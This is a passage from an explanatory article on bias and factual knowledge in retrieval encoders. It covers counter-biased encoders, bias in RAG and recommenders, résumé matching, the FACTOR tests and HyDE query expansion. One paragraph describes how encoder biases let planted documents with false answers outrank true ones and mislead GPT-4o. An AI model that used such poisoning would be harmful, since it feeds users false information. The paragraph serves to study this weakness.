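The slope s measures how sensitive the system is to the encoder's bias. If s is 1, any change in that bias passes fully into the answers, and if s is 0, none of it does. All six models were highly sensitive on gender. They were generally less sensitive on politics and varied a good deal, with the Gemma models hardly responding at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers have trained chat models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the famous names they give. A model with a strong bias of its own could still be influenced by the documents. Mistral, for example, leaned much further left than the Gemma models but was more sensitive.

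### Biasing the encoder the other way

If the language model leans towards men, a perfectly neutral encoder leaves that lean in place. Kim and colleagues therefore propose an encoder that leans towards women, so that the two biases cancel. Ignoring the noise, the system reaches a score of 0 when:

E = −L/s

If L is −0.3 and s is 0.5, the encoder needs a score of +0.6 to cancel the bias, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If L is −0.5 and s is only 0.2, the encoder would need a score of +2.5, but the scale ends at 1. An encoder that returned only documents about women would still leave this system at −0.3. The researchers found this problem in Qwen 2 7B, whose political lean was too strong and whose sensitivity was too low for any encoder to balance it.

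The remedy worked well where sensitivity was high. All three Llama models reached balance on gender with an encoder scoring between 0.32 and 0.38, so a 109-million-parameter encoder could offset the gender bias of a model with 405 billion parameters. The gender-balancing encoders also retrieved about as well as the original. They scored between 0.519 and 0.528 on a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, and the original scored 0.526. Some of the encoders for political balance did worse, and the one that balanced Llama 8B fell to 0.481.

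Two simpler methods did worse. Shifting each query's vector towards the vector for "female" also changed the bias, but reduced the relevance score to about 0.42. Picking at random from the top eight documents barely changed the bias, because most of those documents concerned men or leaned left.

The equation is less reliable for choosing an encoder than it looks. When E is 0, the system should score about the same as the language model alone, but this is far off for Llama 8B's political answers. The system scored −0.50 with the original encoder, and Kim and colleagues report that it would reach 0 with an encoder scoring 0.40. A straight line through those two points has a slope of about 0.6 and gives a system score of about −0.24 when E is 0, while the model alone scored −0.85. This large shift towards the centre is included in the equation's noise term.

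Kim and colleagues attribute the extra term to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. A simpler explanation may be that if a model follows the document 60% of the time, its own leaning can show only in the other 40% of answers, which would shrink −0.85 to −0.34. This explanation fits the gender results much less well. Either way, an operator who calculated the encoder's target from L and s would overshoot here, and would do better to try several encoders in the finished system.

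### Can one counter-biased encoder serve different systems?

A counter-biased encoder may suit only one combination of language model and document collection. The political results support this concern for the language model. Llama 8B needed an encoder scoring 0.40, Mistral 0.53 and Llama 405B only 0.04, while Gemma 27B needed one that leaned slightly left, at −0.22. By the same rough linear calculation, using Llama 8B's encoder with Llama 405B would produce a system score of about +0.36, or 68% conservative answers. On gender, the Llama models needed such similar encoders that sharing one would do little harm.

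Kim and colleagues built small balanced collections, with 352 documents for gender and 2,564 for politics, and chose an encoder that brought Llama 405B's score close to 0. When they then varied the proportions of the collections, the system's score changed linearly with the collection's, so the encoder remained a good choice only after small changes. The relation was not linear for an encoder they had deliberately pushed too far.

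They also replaced the whole collection, for example by swapping one set of Wikipedia passages for another. The lines looked much the same, which suggests that sensitivity depends mainly on the language model and the task. But the same encoder may not balance both collections, because an encoder's score depends on the documents available. On politics, the same encoders scored in a lower range with the new collection than with the old one.

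As the researchers point out, companies often keep the same components for some time, so an encoder chosen for one system could still be useful. But they offer no way to choose it without test questions and a language model of similar sensitivity. The bias also stays in the vectors, so if a company used the same encoder for an ordinary search page, its users would see the counter-bias with nothing to cancel it.

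Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to the work of building a dataset, retraining the encoder and repeating the experiments. Each of Kim's encoders took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor, but an LLM-based encoder may have at least 70 times as many parameters. Zhao and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and instead change how documents are selected. They split the collection by group, retrieve candidates from each part, and order them to keep relevance high and the predicted skew of the answers below 0.1.

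Their prediction extends Kim's equation to as many as five documents, with a separate weight for each position:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + L + noise

The weights differed by language model. Llama 8B relied mostly on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B relied more on the later ones for gender. The equation predicted the skew for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings. The method also reduced bias in most settings without retraining, but it requires a group label on every document, and the operator has to fit the weights to each language model.

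### Does retrieval raise or lower bias?

Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary retrieval with no retrieval. In their gender test, the language model chose between a man and a woman with the same occupation, such as the philosophers Plato and Susanne Langer. Llama 8B was almost balanced without retrieval, at −0.073, but scored −0.8 when given one retrieved biography. On politics, retrieval moved its score closer to zero, from −0.72 to −0.30.

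The baseline for the apparently severe amplification of gender bias depends heavily on the form of the question. The same Llama model scored −0.52 in Kim's test, where it had to come up with a name itself. Mistral's baseline is even less informative. Without documents, it refused every gender question, which gave it a perfect score of 0. With one document, it refused fewer than 1% and scored −0.782. Retrieval mostly turned refusals into answers, so there were no earlier answers to compare them with.

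The skew came from what the system retrieved. About 75% of the biographies in the collection were of men, as were 90% of the top results. GTE-base may be biased toward biographies of men, or the women in the collection may have matched fewer of the occupations. The political collection was exactly balanced, and the encoder's score on it was −0.12. With 200 questions, an unbiased encoder would score at least that far from 0 about 9% of the time. Retrieving more biographies reduced the skew somewhat, moving Qwen's gender score from −0.791 with one document to −0.482 with five.

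In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) varied the documents more deliberately and ran tests in English, Chinese and Japanese. Their benchmark, BBQ, includes questions like the one in Hida's study about the man, the woman and the secretary, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A positive score means the wrong answers tend to favour the historically advantaged group.

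The collection had 66,695 single sentences from datasets of stereotypes. Each stereotype, such as that women can't drive, had a counterpart that made the same claim about men. The researchers retrieved ten sentences at a time from the stereotypes alone, from the counterparts alone, or from both. These are the English results for GPT-3.5 on questions that the text does not answer:

| Type of bias | No retrieval | Stereotypes | Both | Counterparts |
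|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Age | 41.79 | 32.61 | 29.67 | 17.83 |
| Race | 10.00 | 24.95 | 16.60 | 6.49 |
| Religion | 8.92 | 14.83 | 8.00 | 2.83 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RAG often amplifies the biases in a collection. Their results support this for the collection of stereotypes, which raised the bias score in 17 of 20 combinations of language model and type of bias. But the mixed collection raised the score in nine, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in three. Age bias usually fell, perhaps because it started so high.

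Chinese showed a similar pattern, with some larger effects. The stereotype collection raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 7.79 to 46.00, but the mixed collection lowered the score for two of the four models tested. In Japanese, every collection raised every model's score, even the one that contradicted the stereotypes. However, the researchers machine-translated the English sentences, and Japanese often omits pronouns, so some sentences had probably lost the contrast between the groups. The Japanese results are therefore weak evidence that retrieval itself increases bias.

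Zhang and colleagues also compared two encoders, OpenAI's ada-002 and Contriever, with BM25, which matches words and uses no encoder. This comparison indicates how much of the effect is due to the encoder. When they searched the mixed collection for gender questions, 59% of the sentences that Contriever retrieved were stereotypes, compared with 49% for ada-002 and 46% for BM25. If stereotypes made up half of the collection, as the pairing implies, Contriever favoured them somewhat. But BM25 gave the highest gender score with four of the five language models, so the bias remained without an encoder, and retrieving fewer stereotypes did not reliably make the answers less stereotyped.

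No ordinary company would fill its knowledge base with sentences like these. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) used more realistic 250-word passages from Wikipedia articles and from C4, a large collection of web pages. When given five of these passages, Llama 3 8B became less biased on nine of ten types of bias. Its overall bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4, but its score for socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5.

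Parihar and Cheng say the variety of the retrieved text disrupts stereotyped answers. Any long passage, even one not chosen by an encoder, might have done the same by distracting the model from the stereotype in the question. The benefit disappeared when the model had to reason step by step before answering; the model then scored 2.77 without retrieval and about 3.5 with it. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

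Whether retrieval raises bias seems to depend much more on the documents and questions than on retrieval itself. Ordinary text can lower bias, text full of stereotypes usually raises it, and a mostly male collection produces mostly male answers. To show that an encoder amplifies bias in RAG, a study would need to compare it with another encoder, or a method like BM25, using the same documents and language model.

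### Text vectors in recommenders

A traditional recommender identifies each user and item only by a number. It learns a vector for each from past clicks, ratings or purchases, and recommends the items whose vectors best fit the user's. It has little data about new users or items, a difficulty known as the cold-start problem.

An encoder can fill the gap by producing a vector from a product's description or a user's profile. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to use such vectors. Some systems start with each item's text vector and adjust it as people click. Others combine the text vector with one learned from behaviour, or train the two to align. A language model may also summarize a user's history in words for another part of the system to use.

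Group differences can enter recommendations through an item's text, for example if an encoder represents a novel differently because of its author's name. They can also enter through the user's text, where users may state or hint at their age, gender or nationality. Click records are another source, because they reflect what earlier users saw as well as what they liked.

New items are especially vulnerable to encoder bias because they have no sales record to offset it. Suppose a bookshop has two equally suitable new novels, and one gets a text score 0.02 lower because of its author's name. With only text scores to use, the shop always ranks that novel second. Once both novels have sold for a while, the shop might weight text and sales equally, which would halve the gap to 0.01 and let strong sales reverse the order. But if few people saw the lower-ranked novel, few will have bought it, so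 the sales record may reinforce the original bias.

Text vectors can also make recommendations fairer by giving little-known items a chance they would not get from a system based only on clicks. Wang and colleagues cite work in which meaning-based information from a language model reduced the advantage of popular items. *How Can Recommender Systems Benefit from Large Language Models* (2023) had pointed to similar benefits from representing rarely chosen items by their full text, but noted that such work neglected item bias within the language model.

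Three years later, there is still little evidence on that bias. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts studies by the source of the bias and by who is affected. It lists 13 studies of social bias against users, but describes social bias against items and their providers as "Rarely studied explicitly". One reason it gives is that researchers seldom know the providers' gender or ethnicity.

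Ma and colleagues write that recommenders may inherit bias when language models serve as item encoders. In context, this refers to popularity and uneven exposure in click records, so the bias would come from the training data. The EPIC paper warns about a different problem, social biases that come from the language model.

### Why audits of chatbots don't settle the matter

Most studies of bias in recommendations from language models test a chatbot that writes the list itself. For example, in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 only details such as a user's age, gender or language. The models' recommendations for music, films and colleges followed gender and cultural stereotypes, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

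Like the work of Schuster and colleagues on hidden states, these results show that models that could serve as the base for an encoder contain stereotypes. But a chatbot's list also depends on the prompt, the order of any options and how the model picks its words. A stereotype that affects those steps may have little effect on a comparison of vectors.

Conversely, a model's hidden states can still encode sensitive attributes after developers have removed the bias from its output, according to evidence cited in *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this problem. The paper describes the relation between changes in the output and changes inside the model as unresolved. An encoder built from a chatbot that gives men and women the same recommendations could therefore still separate them.

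Jiang and Bao (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, fine-tuned LLaMA on records of films and video games, and traced unfairness between groups of items to both users' past behaviour and the language model's associations. Wang and colleagues report that language models without further training tend to favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but that training them on recommendation data strengthens their preference for popular items. An audit of the original chatbot, before this training, would miss that change.

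### Gender in résumé matching

The most direct evidence about what training adds comes from job recommendation. In *CONFIT V2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two BERT-type encoders, E5-base and Jina-v2-base, to place résumés near suitable job posts. They used a hiring company's records of who had been accepted or rejected for an interview. This study changed the encoders' training data, whereas Wilson and Caliskan's name audits tested finished encoders.

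The company's records normally leave out gender. For a test, Yu and colleagues put it back where candidates had volunteered it, which was the case for about 15% of the résumés. They then measured the average share of men among the ten highest-ranked résumés for each job:

| Training method | Men in top ten, trained without gender | Men in top ten, trained with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 75.6% |
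| With new hard non-matches | 66.7% | 69.7% |

With standard training, adding gender widened the gap between men's and women's shares by about 10 percentage points, from 40.9 to 51.3. With the new method of choosing non-matches, the gap widened by about 6 points. The gap changes by twice as much as the men's share because each additional place for a man is one fewer for a woman.

Both versions started from the same kind of pretrained encoder, so the base model can't explain the difference between them. The difference must come from the gender information in the training text, unless it is chance variation between training runs. Contrastive training would be expected to have this effect, because it tends to strengthen gender as a cue wherever gender helps predict a match.

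It is harder to say which of the four results is fair. Men made up 72% of the candidates overall, so three of the four top-ten lists had a slightly smaller share of men than the pool. But the share of men differed between industries, so 70% could be too high for one job and too low for another. Yu and colleagues also did not compare equally qualified men and women.

The new non-matches reduced the men's share even when the training text left out gender. The standard method used résumés that recruiters had rejected, while the new one used unlabelled résumés that the encoder had scored fairly close to the job, in the top 3% to 4% of pairs. Yu and colleagues argue that such difficult examples force the encoder to rely on something other than gender. But the change also removed the recruiters' rejections from the non-matches. If recruiters had rejected women more often than equally qualified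 men, removing those rejections could have narrowed the gap by itself. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

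## What encoders keep of a language model's factual knowledge

The warning about LLM-based encoders also covers hallucination. For an encoder, that could mean false or missing knowledge in the weights, or a failure to rank true text above false text. Researchers have compared encoders with their own base models on factual knowledge, but not on social bias. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tests 12 retrieval models and their base models on the same factual questions. The retrieval model was less accurate in every pair, by 12 to 43 percentage points, with a median of 28.

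Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training improves retrieval but reduces factual knowledge. If they are right, the main problem is that encoders lose their base models' factual knowledge, rather than that they inherit their falsehoods. But the study used different methods to extract answers from encoders and base models, which could account for part of the apparent loss.

### The FACTOR comparison

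The questions come from FACTOR, a benchmark that Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. They built it from Wikipedia articles, news stories and expert answers. Each question gives the opening of a document and four versions of the next sentence. The true version comes from the document. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote the three false versions by altering a detail, and in the Wikipedia questions they differ from the original by only about two words. In one example, a man named Donne becomes the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982 and, after completing his term, Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes 1985 to 1987, and another says that he declined the post.

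Nine of the 12 retrieval models are encoders. Four of the encoders are built from Mistral-7B, including two used in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé audit, and the other five are built from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 models. The other three retrieval models are rerankers, which process a query and a document together and output a relevance score. Search systems often use a reranker to reorder the encoder's top results.

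Wu and colleagues took each base model's answer to be the completion with the lowest perplexity, a measure that falls as the model assigns a text higher probability. For the encoders, the query was the opening plus an instruction to find the factually correct completion, and the answer was the completion with the highest cosine similarity to the query. The base models typically scored 60–70% and the encoders 25–35%. Some rerankers did better than the encoders, but still much worse than their base models.

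Guessing would score 25%, so the encoders hardly did better than chance. The best encoder scored 33.3%, which is what a model would score if it could answer about 11% of the questions and guessed the rest. Its base model's 67.4% corresponds to being able to answer about 57%.

Wu and colleagues report only how often each model was right, so these scores can't show whether encoders repeat their base models' mistakes. Their set of models would allow a test of this. When an encoder and its base model both get a question wrong, they would choose the same false sentence a third of the time by chance. If they agreed much more often than that, and more often than the encoder agreed with other language models, it would be good evidence that the encoder inherited falsehoods from its base model.

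### Two ways of reading out an answer

The four completions share nearly all their words, so which one has the lowest perplexity depends on the words that differ. Suppose a base model gives "1985" a probability of 0.2 and "1987" a probability of 0.02, and every other word is equally likely in both versions. The sentence with 1985 then has the lower perplexity, however long the text is. The model would still answer correctly if the right year were only slightly more probable than the wrong ones.

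Cosine similarity doesn't isolate the changed word in this way. The encoder compresses each completion into one vector, and changing 1985 to 1987 moves that vector slightly. Whether it moves towards the vector of the opening may have little to do with which year is right.

The encoder also has to represent each completion without seeing the opening. A sentence saying that "he" became Chief Justice in 1985 doesn't identify anyone, so its vector can't reflect whether the statement is true. For the encoder to answer correctly, the opening's vector would have to predict the next sentence, which contrastive training doesn't require. A false completion may even score as more relevant than the true one. One says Donne became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1985, which repeats a phrase from the opening that the true completion lacks.

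The base models may also have had an advantage unrelated to factual knowledge. The true completions are published sentences, and recent models may have seen them word for word in training. Muhlgay and colleagues avoided this problem by testing older models on text outside their training data, and none scored above 58% on the Wikipedia questions. They also found that about 13% of the false completions in a Wikipedia sample were not self-consistent, so a model could reject some of them without knowing the facts.

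The results for rerankers suggest that this explains only part of the gap. A reranker processes the opening and the completion together, so it has the context to identify who "he" is, yet all three did much worse than their base models. However, rerankers output a relevance score, which is not directly comparable with perplexity.

An easy check would be to score the base models by cosine similarity too. If Mistral-7B also got about 25% that way, the test would be failing to detect knowledge the model demonstrably has. The opposite check, scoring an encoder by perplexity, needs an encoder that can still generate text, such as GritLM-7B.

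### What a probe could show

Training a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states would better separate lost knowledge from knowledge that is present but not read out. Language models seem to represent this difference between true and false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason: true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so tracking truth helps a model predict the text that follows. Contrastive training does not reward tracking truth in this way.

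In *DePass* (2025), probes on Llama and Qwen models were often more than 90% accurate in the middle-to-late layers. If a probe were equally accurate on an encoder made from one of these models, the knowledge would have survived conversion and the cosine test would have missed it. A drop to 60% would support Wu and colleagues' conclusion. The researcher would have to probe every layer of both models, because knowledge might survive inside the network without reaching the encoder's vector. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaks in the middle layers, while an encoder takes its vector from the last layer.

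The probe would also need a baseline, since it might learn patterns of wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one by training a classifier on the words alone. In one earlier experiment, probes trained on statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about translations, while the words-only classifier was 50% accurate. In another, the probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. One probe got 7% right and the words-only classifier got none, which suggests that both had learned cues that reversed between the two sets of statements.

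Nobody appears to have published a truth probe on an LLM-based encoder. The closest work is *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), in which Yao, Wang and Zuccon trained probes on Llama 2 7B and on RepLlama, an encoder made from it with LoRA. The probe received a query and up to five passages, and had to pick the relevant one. In the deeper layers, accuracy was 18–22% higher with the encoder's hidden states than with the base model's. Conversion had therefore made information about relevance easier to extract, but a model could get better at recognising relevance while losing facts.

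Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, came closer to a causal test of inheritance, using BERT. They picked 284 questions that BERT and an encoder made from it could both match to the right passage. They then overwrote the relevant facts in the original BERT with false ones and trained the edited model as an encoder. The new encoder still lacked between 81% and 100% of the facts they had successfully removed from BERT, depending on the editing method.

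This is good evidence that an encoder can inherit gaps in its base model's knowledge. It doesn't show that encoders inherit false beliefs, because the test measured only whether the model could still pick the right passage and didn't check whether it now preferred one containing the false replacement. The editing may also have damaged the model's representation of the whole topic. Yao and colleagues found that some of Reichman and Heck's other results held for BERT but not for Llama, so this one may not hold for LLM-based encoders.

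Encoders may still hold more factual information than cosine similarities between their vectors show. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) trained a single linear layer on top of text encoders to predict which facts a given language model knows, and the predictions were very good in most cases. The layer might partly be learning which people and places are well known, but even that information would have to be in the vectors.

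### More candidates and paraphrased answers

Wu and colleagues also tested the best encoder, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, in a setting more like a search engine. When they added 996 completions from other questions to the original four, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among all 1,000. They interpret the drop as acute sensitivity to the number of candidates. However, in four-fifths of the questions that the encoder had answered correctly, none of the additions outranked the true sentence. The encoder was good at rejecting sentences about other subjects, and its main difficulty was with the three near-copies among the original four completions.

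They then asked whether the correct answers depended on knowledge or on similarity. For each model they report on, the true completion had a higher average similarity score when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. With SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the averages were 0.678 and 0.652. This is weak evidence, because the model chooses the completion with the highest score, so the true completion will usually score higher when it is chosen. If four completions were given random scores between 0 and 1, the true one would average 0.8 when it was chosen and 0.4 when it was not.

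In the more informative paraphrase test, GPT-4.1 rewrote only the true completions, keeping their meaning but making them resemble the opening as little as possible. SFR-Embedding-Mistral's accuracy fell to about 30% on questions it had previously answered correctly. A reranker did about as badly, though the paper's text and chart name different rerankers.

Some of this fall would have happened with any rewording. By the estimate above, the encoder got about 11% of the answers right from stored knowledge and another 22% by luck, so two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky. If a harmless rewording left the knowledge intact but changed which other answers were right by luck, accuracy on the questions it originally got right would drop from 100% to about 50%. The remaining fall, from 50% to 30%, is better evidence that the encoder relied on wording.

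Wu and colleagues did not run this test on the base models. Mistral-7B might also assign a lower probability to an awkward paraphrase than to a fluent falsehood. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that language models' own representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. The encoder's dependence on wording may therefore come from the base model rather than from contrastive training.

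### Near-identical texts with different facts

An encoder can fail to tell a true text from a false near-copy even when the task requires no stored knowledge. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) gave an 80-million-parameter encoder based on Qwen3 an original text, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite with the facts intact. One near-copy changed magnesium to beryllium in a description of particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

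The rewrites were at a disadvantage because they averaged 574 words, while the originals averaged 116. But the altered copy was also closer on average than the rewrite in the quarter of cases where rewriting lengthened the text least. Changing one word in a long text evidently moves the vector very little, which would make FACTOR difficult for an encoder regardless of what facts it encodes. Much larger encoders might be more sensitive to such changes.

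Adeola then trained the encoder to prefer faithful rewrites. It preferred them in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but became worse at other tasks. A classifier used the encoder's vectors to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. Precision in a retrieval test fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. The training had taught the encoder to penalise missing information as well as wrong information. This is a serious drawback for search, because a query leaves out almost everything in the document it should find.

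Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) built a test from groups of four near-identical drug reports, which differed in details such as the measured strength of a drug's effect. Retrieval by cosine similarity ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random within a group. The test had just 40 documents, but many real collections also contain near-identical documents, such as financial results for successive quarters.

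Encoders can also miss plain details when there are no near-copies. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested encoders on 404 short Chinese queries and 3,024 image captions. For the query "purple flower", some encoders ranked captions about purple butterflies too high. Finding a caption about lavender for this query requires knowing that lavender is purple. The best encoder, a 7-billion-parameter GTE model, scored 86.6 out of 100 on a ranking measure, while people scored 97.8.

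Size was a poor guide to the results, even though a larger base model should know more facts. A GTE encoder with 0.1 billion parameters scored 79.7, while one with 1.5 billion scored 77.4. The 7-billion-parameter E5 encoder made from Mistral scored about the same as the smallest E5, though the Chinese text may have put the Mistral encoder at a disadvantage. Knowledge in a base model therefore doesn't automatically improve the encoder's rankings.

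Training on keywords and summaries of captions raised another 0.1-billion-parameter encoder's score from 78.9 to 91.8, well above the 7-billion-parameter model's, but its score on a search of product titles fell from 64.6 to 60.2. The researchers call this the "granularity dilemma". In a search for the second season of the television show *Alone*, an encoder trained to represent every detail could give too much weight to "Season 2" and too little to the show itself.

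### Edits that an encoder should ignore

For some purposes, an encoder should ignore the kind of change it must detect to do well on FACTOR. Fact-checkers use encoders to find out whether someone has already checked a claim, and people alter claims as they share them. A post that changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", or that denies the original claim, may still need the same fact-check.

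*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make such edits and tested 11 encoders. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2 are both built from the LLM Mistral-7B. The table shows the change in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right fact-check ranks nearer the top. The encoder searches short statements of checked claims in the first three columns and full articles in the last.

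| Encoder | One negation | Heavy typos | All names replaced | All names replaced (full articles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | +0.2 | −8.4 | −9.8 | −3.7 |
| sentence-t5-large | −27.2 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −11.9 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −13.0 |

The two LLM-based encoders lost less than three points with every type of edit when they searched short statements. But when they searched full articles, replacing all the names lowered their scores by 9 to 13 points. Magomere and colleagues suggest that changed names matter more when the target text is long.

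They attribute the general robustness to the larger base models and their more varied training text. If they are right, converting the base models to encoders preserved something useful. The comparison can't confirm this, because the smaller encoders also differ in their training pairs. The poor result for sentence-t5-large on negation probably comes from its training pairs, which used contradictory sentences as non-matches.

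A reranker made up for some of the weaker encoders' losses, but it was itself sensitive to negation. With SFR-Embedding-Mistral, reranking raised the loss caused by one negation from 1.2 to 6.4 points. Searches of full articles still lost about 10 points after reranking when all the names had changed.

Three remedies improved how all-mpnet-base-v2, a small encoder that takes little compute to run, handled claims with replaced names. Its score on these claims was 66 at first. Fine-tuning it on matched claims and fact-checks raised the score to 80, training it to give original and edited claims similar vectors raised it to 77, and having GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search raised it to 75. Combining them raised it to 89. On new claims from other sources, the best combination was fine-tuning and rewriting, which raised the score from 52.5 to 62.1. NV-Embed-v2 scored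 64.0 on the same claims without any remedy.

### Short, early and literal matches

An encoder can also rank a document that answers a question below one that only mentions its subject. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested encoders for several biases in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using 250 pairs of documents for each bias. The encoders scored a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by more text. They also scored a document higher if the answer came at the beginning, if the document repeated the name in the query, or if it spelled the name the same way. For example, when a query used the name "Seyhun", a document with that spelling scored higher than an otherwise identical one with "Houshang Seyhoun".

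The hardest test combined these biases. One document repeated the name from the query but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. Even the best model, ReasonIR-8B, which was made from Llama 3.1 8B, chose the document with the answer only 8.0% of the time. The others, mostly BERT-type encoders, chose it between 0.4% and 7.6% of the time.

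The test is deliberately extreme. For a question about a video game's publisher, the document containing the answer was mostly about a town in Nigeria, so it could reasonably get a low score for overall relevance. The separate tests are more realistic. Fayyaz and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the preference for early text emerges in contrastive training and gets worse with further fine-tuning, including in RepLlama. So at least one of these weaknesses seems to come from conversion rather than from the language model.

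Someone could use these biases to plant false information. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the misleading document, the encoders scored that document above the one with the true answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when it received the document with the true answer, but with the false one it performed 34% worse than with no document.

### Entailment tuning

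In *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning*, Dai, Liu and Xiong (2024) tried to teach encoders to distinguish passages that answer a question from passages that only mention its subject. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. They observed that a passage answering "When was the film *Titanic* released?" must entail that the film has a known release date, whereas a passage about its actors need not.

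The method adds a stage before contrastive training. Rules turn each question into a claim of this kind, such as "There exists a known time when …". The claim is placed after a passage that answers the question, with the words "entails that" between them. Training hides each word of the claim with 80% probability, and the model has to fill in the gaps using the passage. This is meant to make the passage's vector reflect what the passage implies. The data also include ordinary pairs of sentences in which one entails the other.

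With BERT, a passage containing the answer ranked first for 48.5% of questions, up from 45.2%, but the share with such a passage in the top 100 barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.4%. Encoders that already had extra training for retrieval gained less. Little of the improvement carried over to the answers a language model wrote. With Llama 2 7B, the average correctness of long answers rose from 3.94 to 3.97 out of 5 on one dataset and from 3.76 to 3.85 on another.

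Dai and colleagues tested entailment tuning only on BERT-type encoders. The method also does not address whether a passage is true. A passage that gives the wrong release date for *Titanic* still entails that the film has a release date. Entailment tuning might therefore help with Fayyaz's documents that lack an answer, but there is no reason to expect it to help with FACTOR's false sentences.

### Should an encoder judge truth?

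Encoders are poorly suited to judging truth because they convert each document to a vector before anyone asks a question and without comparing it with other documents. A single closeness score also has to serve users with different needs, such as someone preparing for a debate who wants passages on both sides. An instruction can specify what a user needs, but when Wu and colleagues used one to ask for the factually correct completion, the encoders still scored close to chance.

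Rerankers have the advantage of reading the query and document together. But developers usually train them, like encoders, to recognise relevance, and neither the FACTOR results nor the tests on edited claims suggest that current rerankers can reliably correct an encoder's factual errors. A reranker trained specifically to check facts might do better.

The model that writes the answer can compare several documents and notice small differences between them. In Zahn and Chana's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 easily confused facts about drugs and gene mutations and answered every question correctly. It only had to find the right statement, not decide whether it was true. A model can do poorly when it gets one misleading source and nothing to compare it with, as GPT-4o did with Fayyaz's false document.

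On this view, the encoder needs to include the true document in the results, even if a false one ranks above it. Wu and colleagues report only how often the true sentence ranked first. How often it reached the top five would be more useful, since many RAG systems pass several documents to the language model. The 1,000-candidate test gives some reason for optimism, because when the true sentence ranked above its near-copies, few unrelated sentences outranked it. Planted documents are a greater danger, since enough of them could fill the whole list.

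Better factual knowledge in the encoder would not always help. People use RAG partly to supply information newer than the language model's training data. An encoder that scored pages by how well they agreed with outdated knowledge, like that of the model in the *HalluLens* example, would rank an old page about the Tokyo Olympics above a new one about the Paris Games.

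## Machine-written text inside queries and training data

A language model's hallucinations can reach an encoder through any text the model wrote, whether in a query, a training example or a document in the collection.

### Searching with an invented answer

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced a widely used way of expanding queries called HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. It is meant for encoders that have learned which documents resemble each other but have never trained on queries paired with relevant documents. HyDE gives such an encoder a document to search with. The system first asks a language model to write a paragraph that answers the query, and may repeat this to get several versions. The encoder then turns each paragraph, and the query itself, into a vector, and the system averages them:

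v = [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Here f is the encoder, q is the query, and d₁ to d_N are the N generated paragraphs. The system returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to v. The user never sees the generated paragraphs.

Those paragraphs may contain false details. Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter them out by acting as a "lossy compressor", because a vector can hold a paragraph's general content but not every detail. If the model writes about the opening of a bridge and gets the year wrong, the paragraph's vector should still be near those of real pages about the opening, which give the right year.

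The argument is plausible for small errors. In Adeola's test, changing one fact in a text barely moved its vector, so encoders' weakness at separating true from false text is an advantage here. But compression won't help if the model writes about the wrong bridge, since the error then affects the whole paragraph. Averaging helps only with errors that differ between paragraphs. With four paragraphs, a mistake in one affects a fifth of the average, but a popular misconception that appears in all four affects four-fifths.

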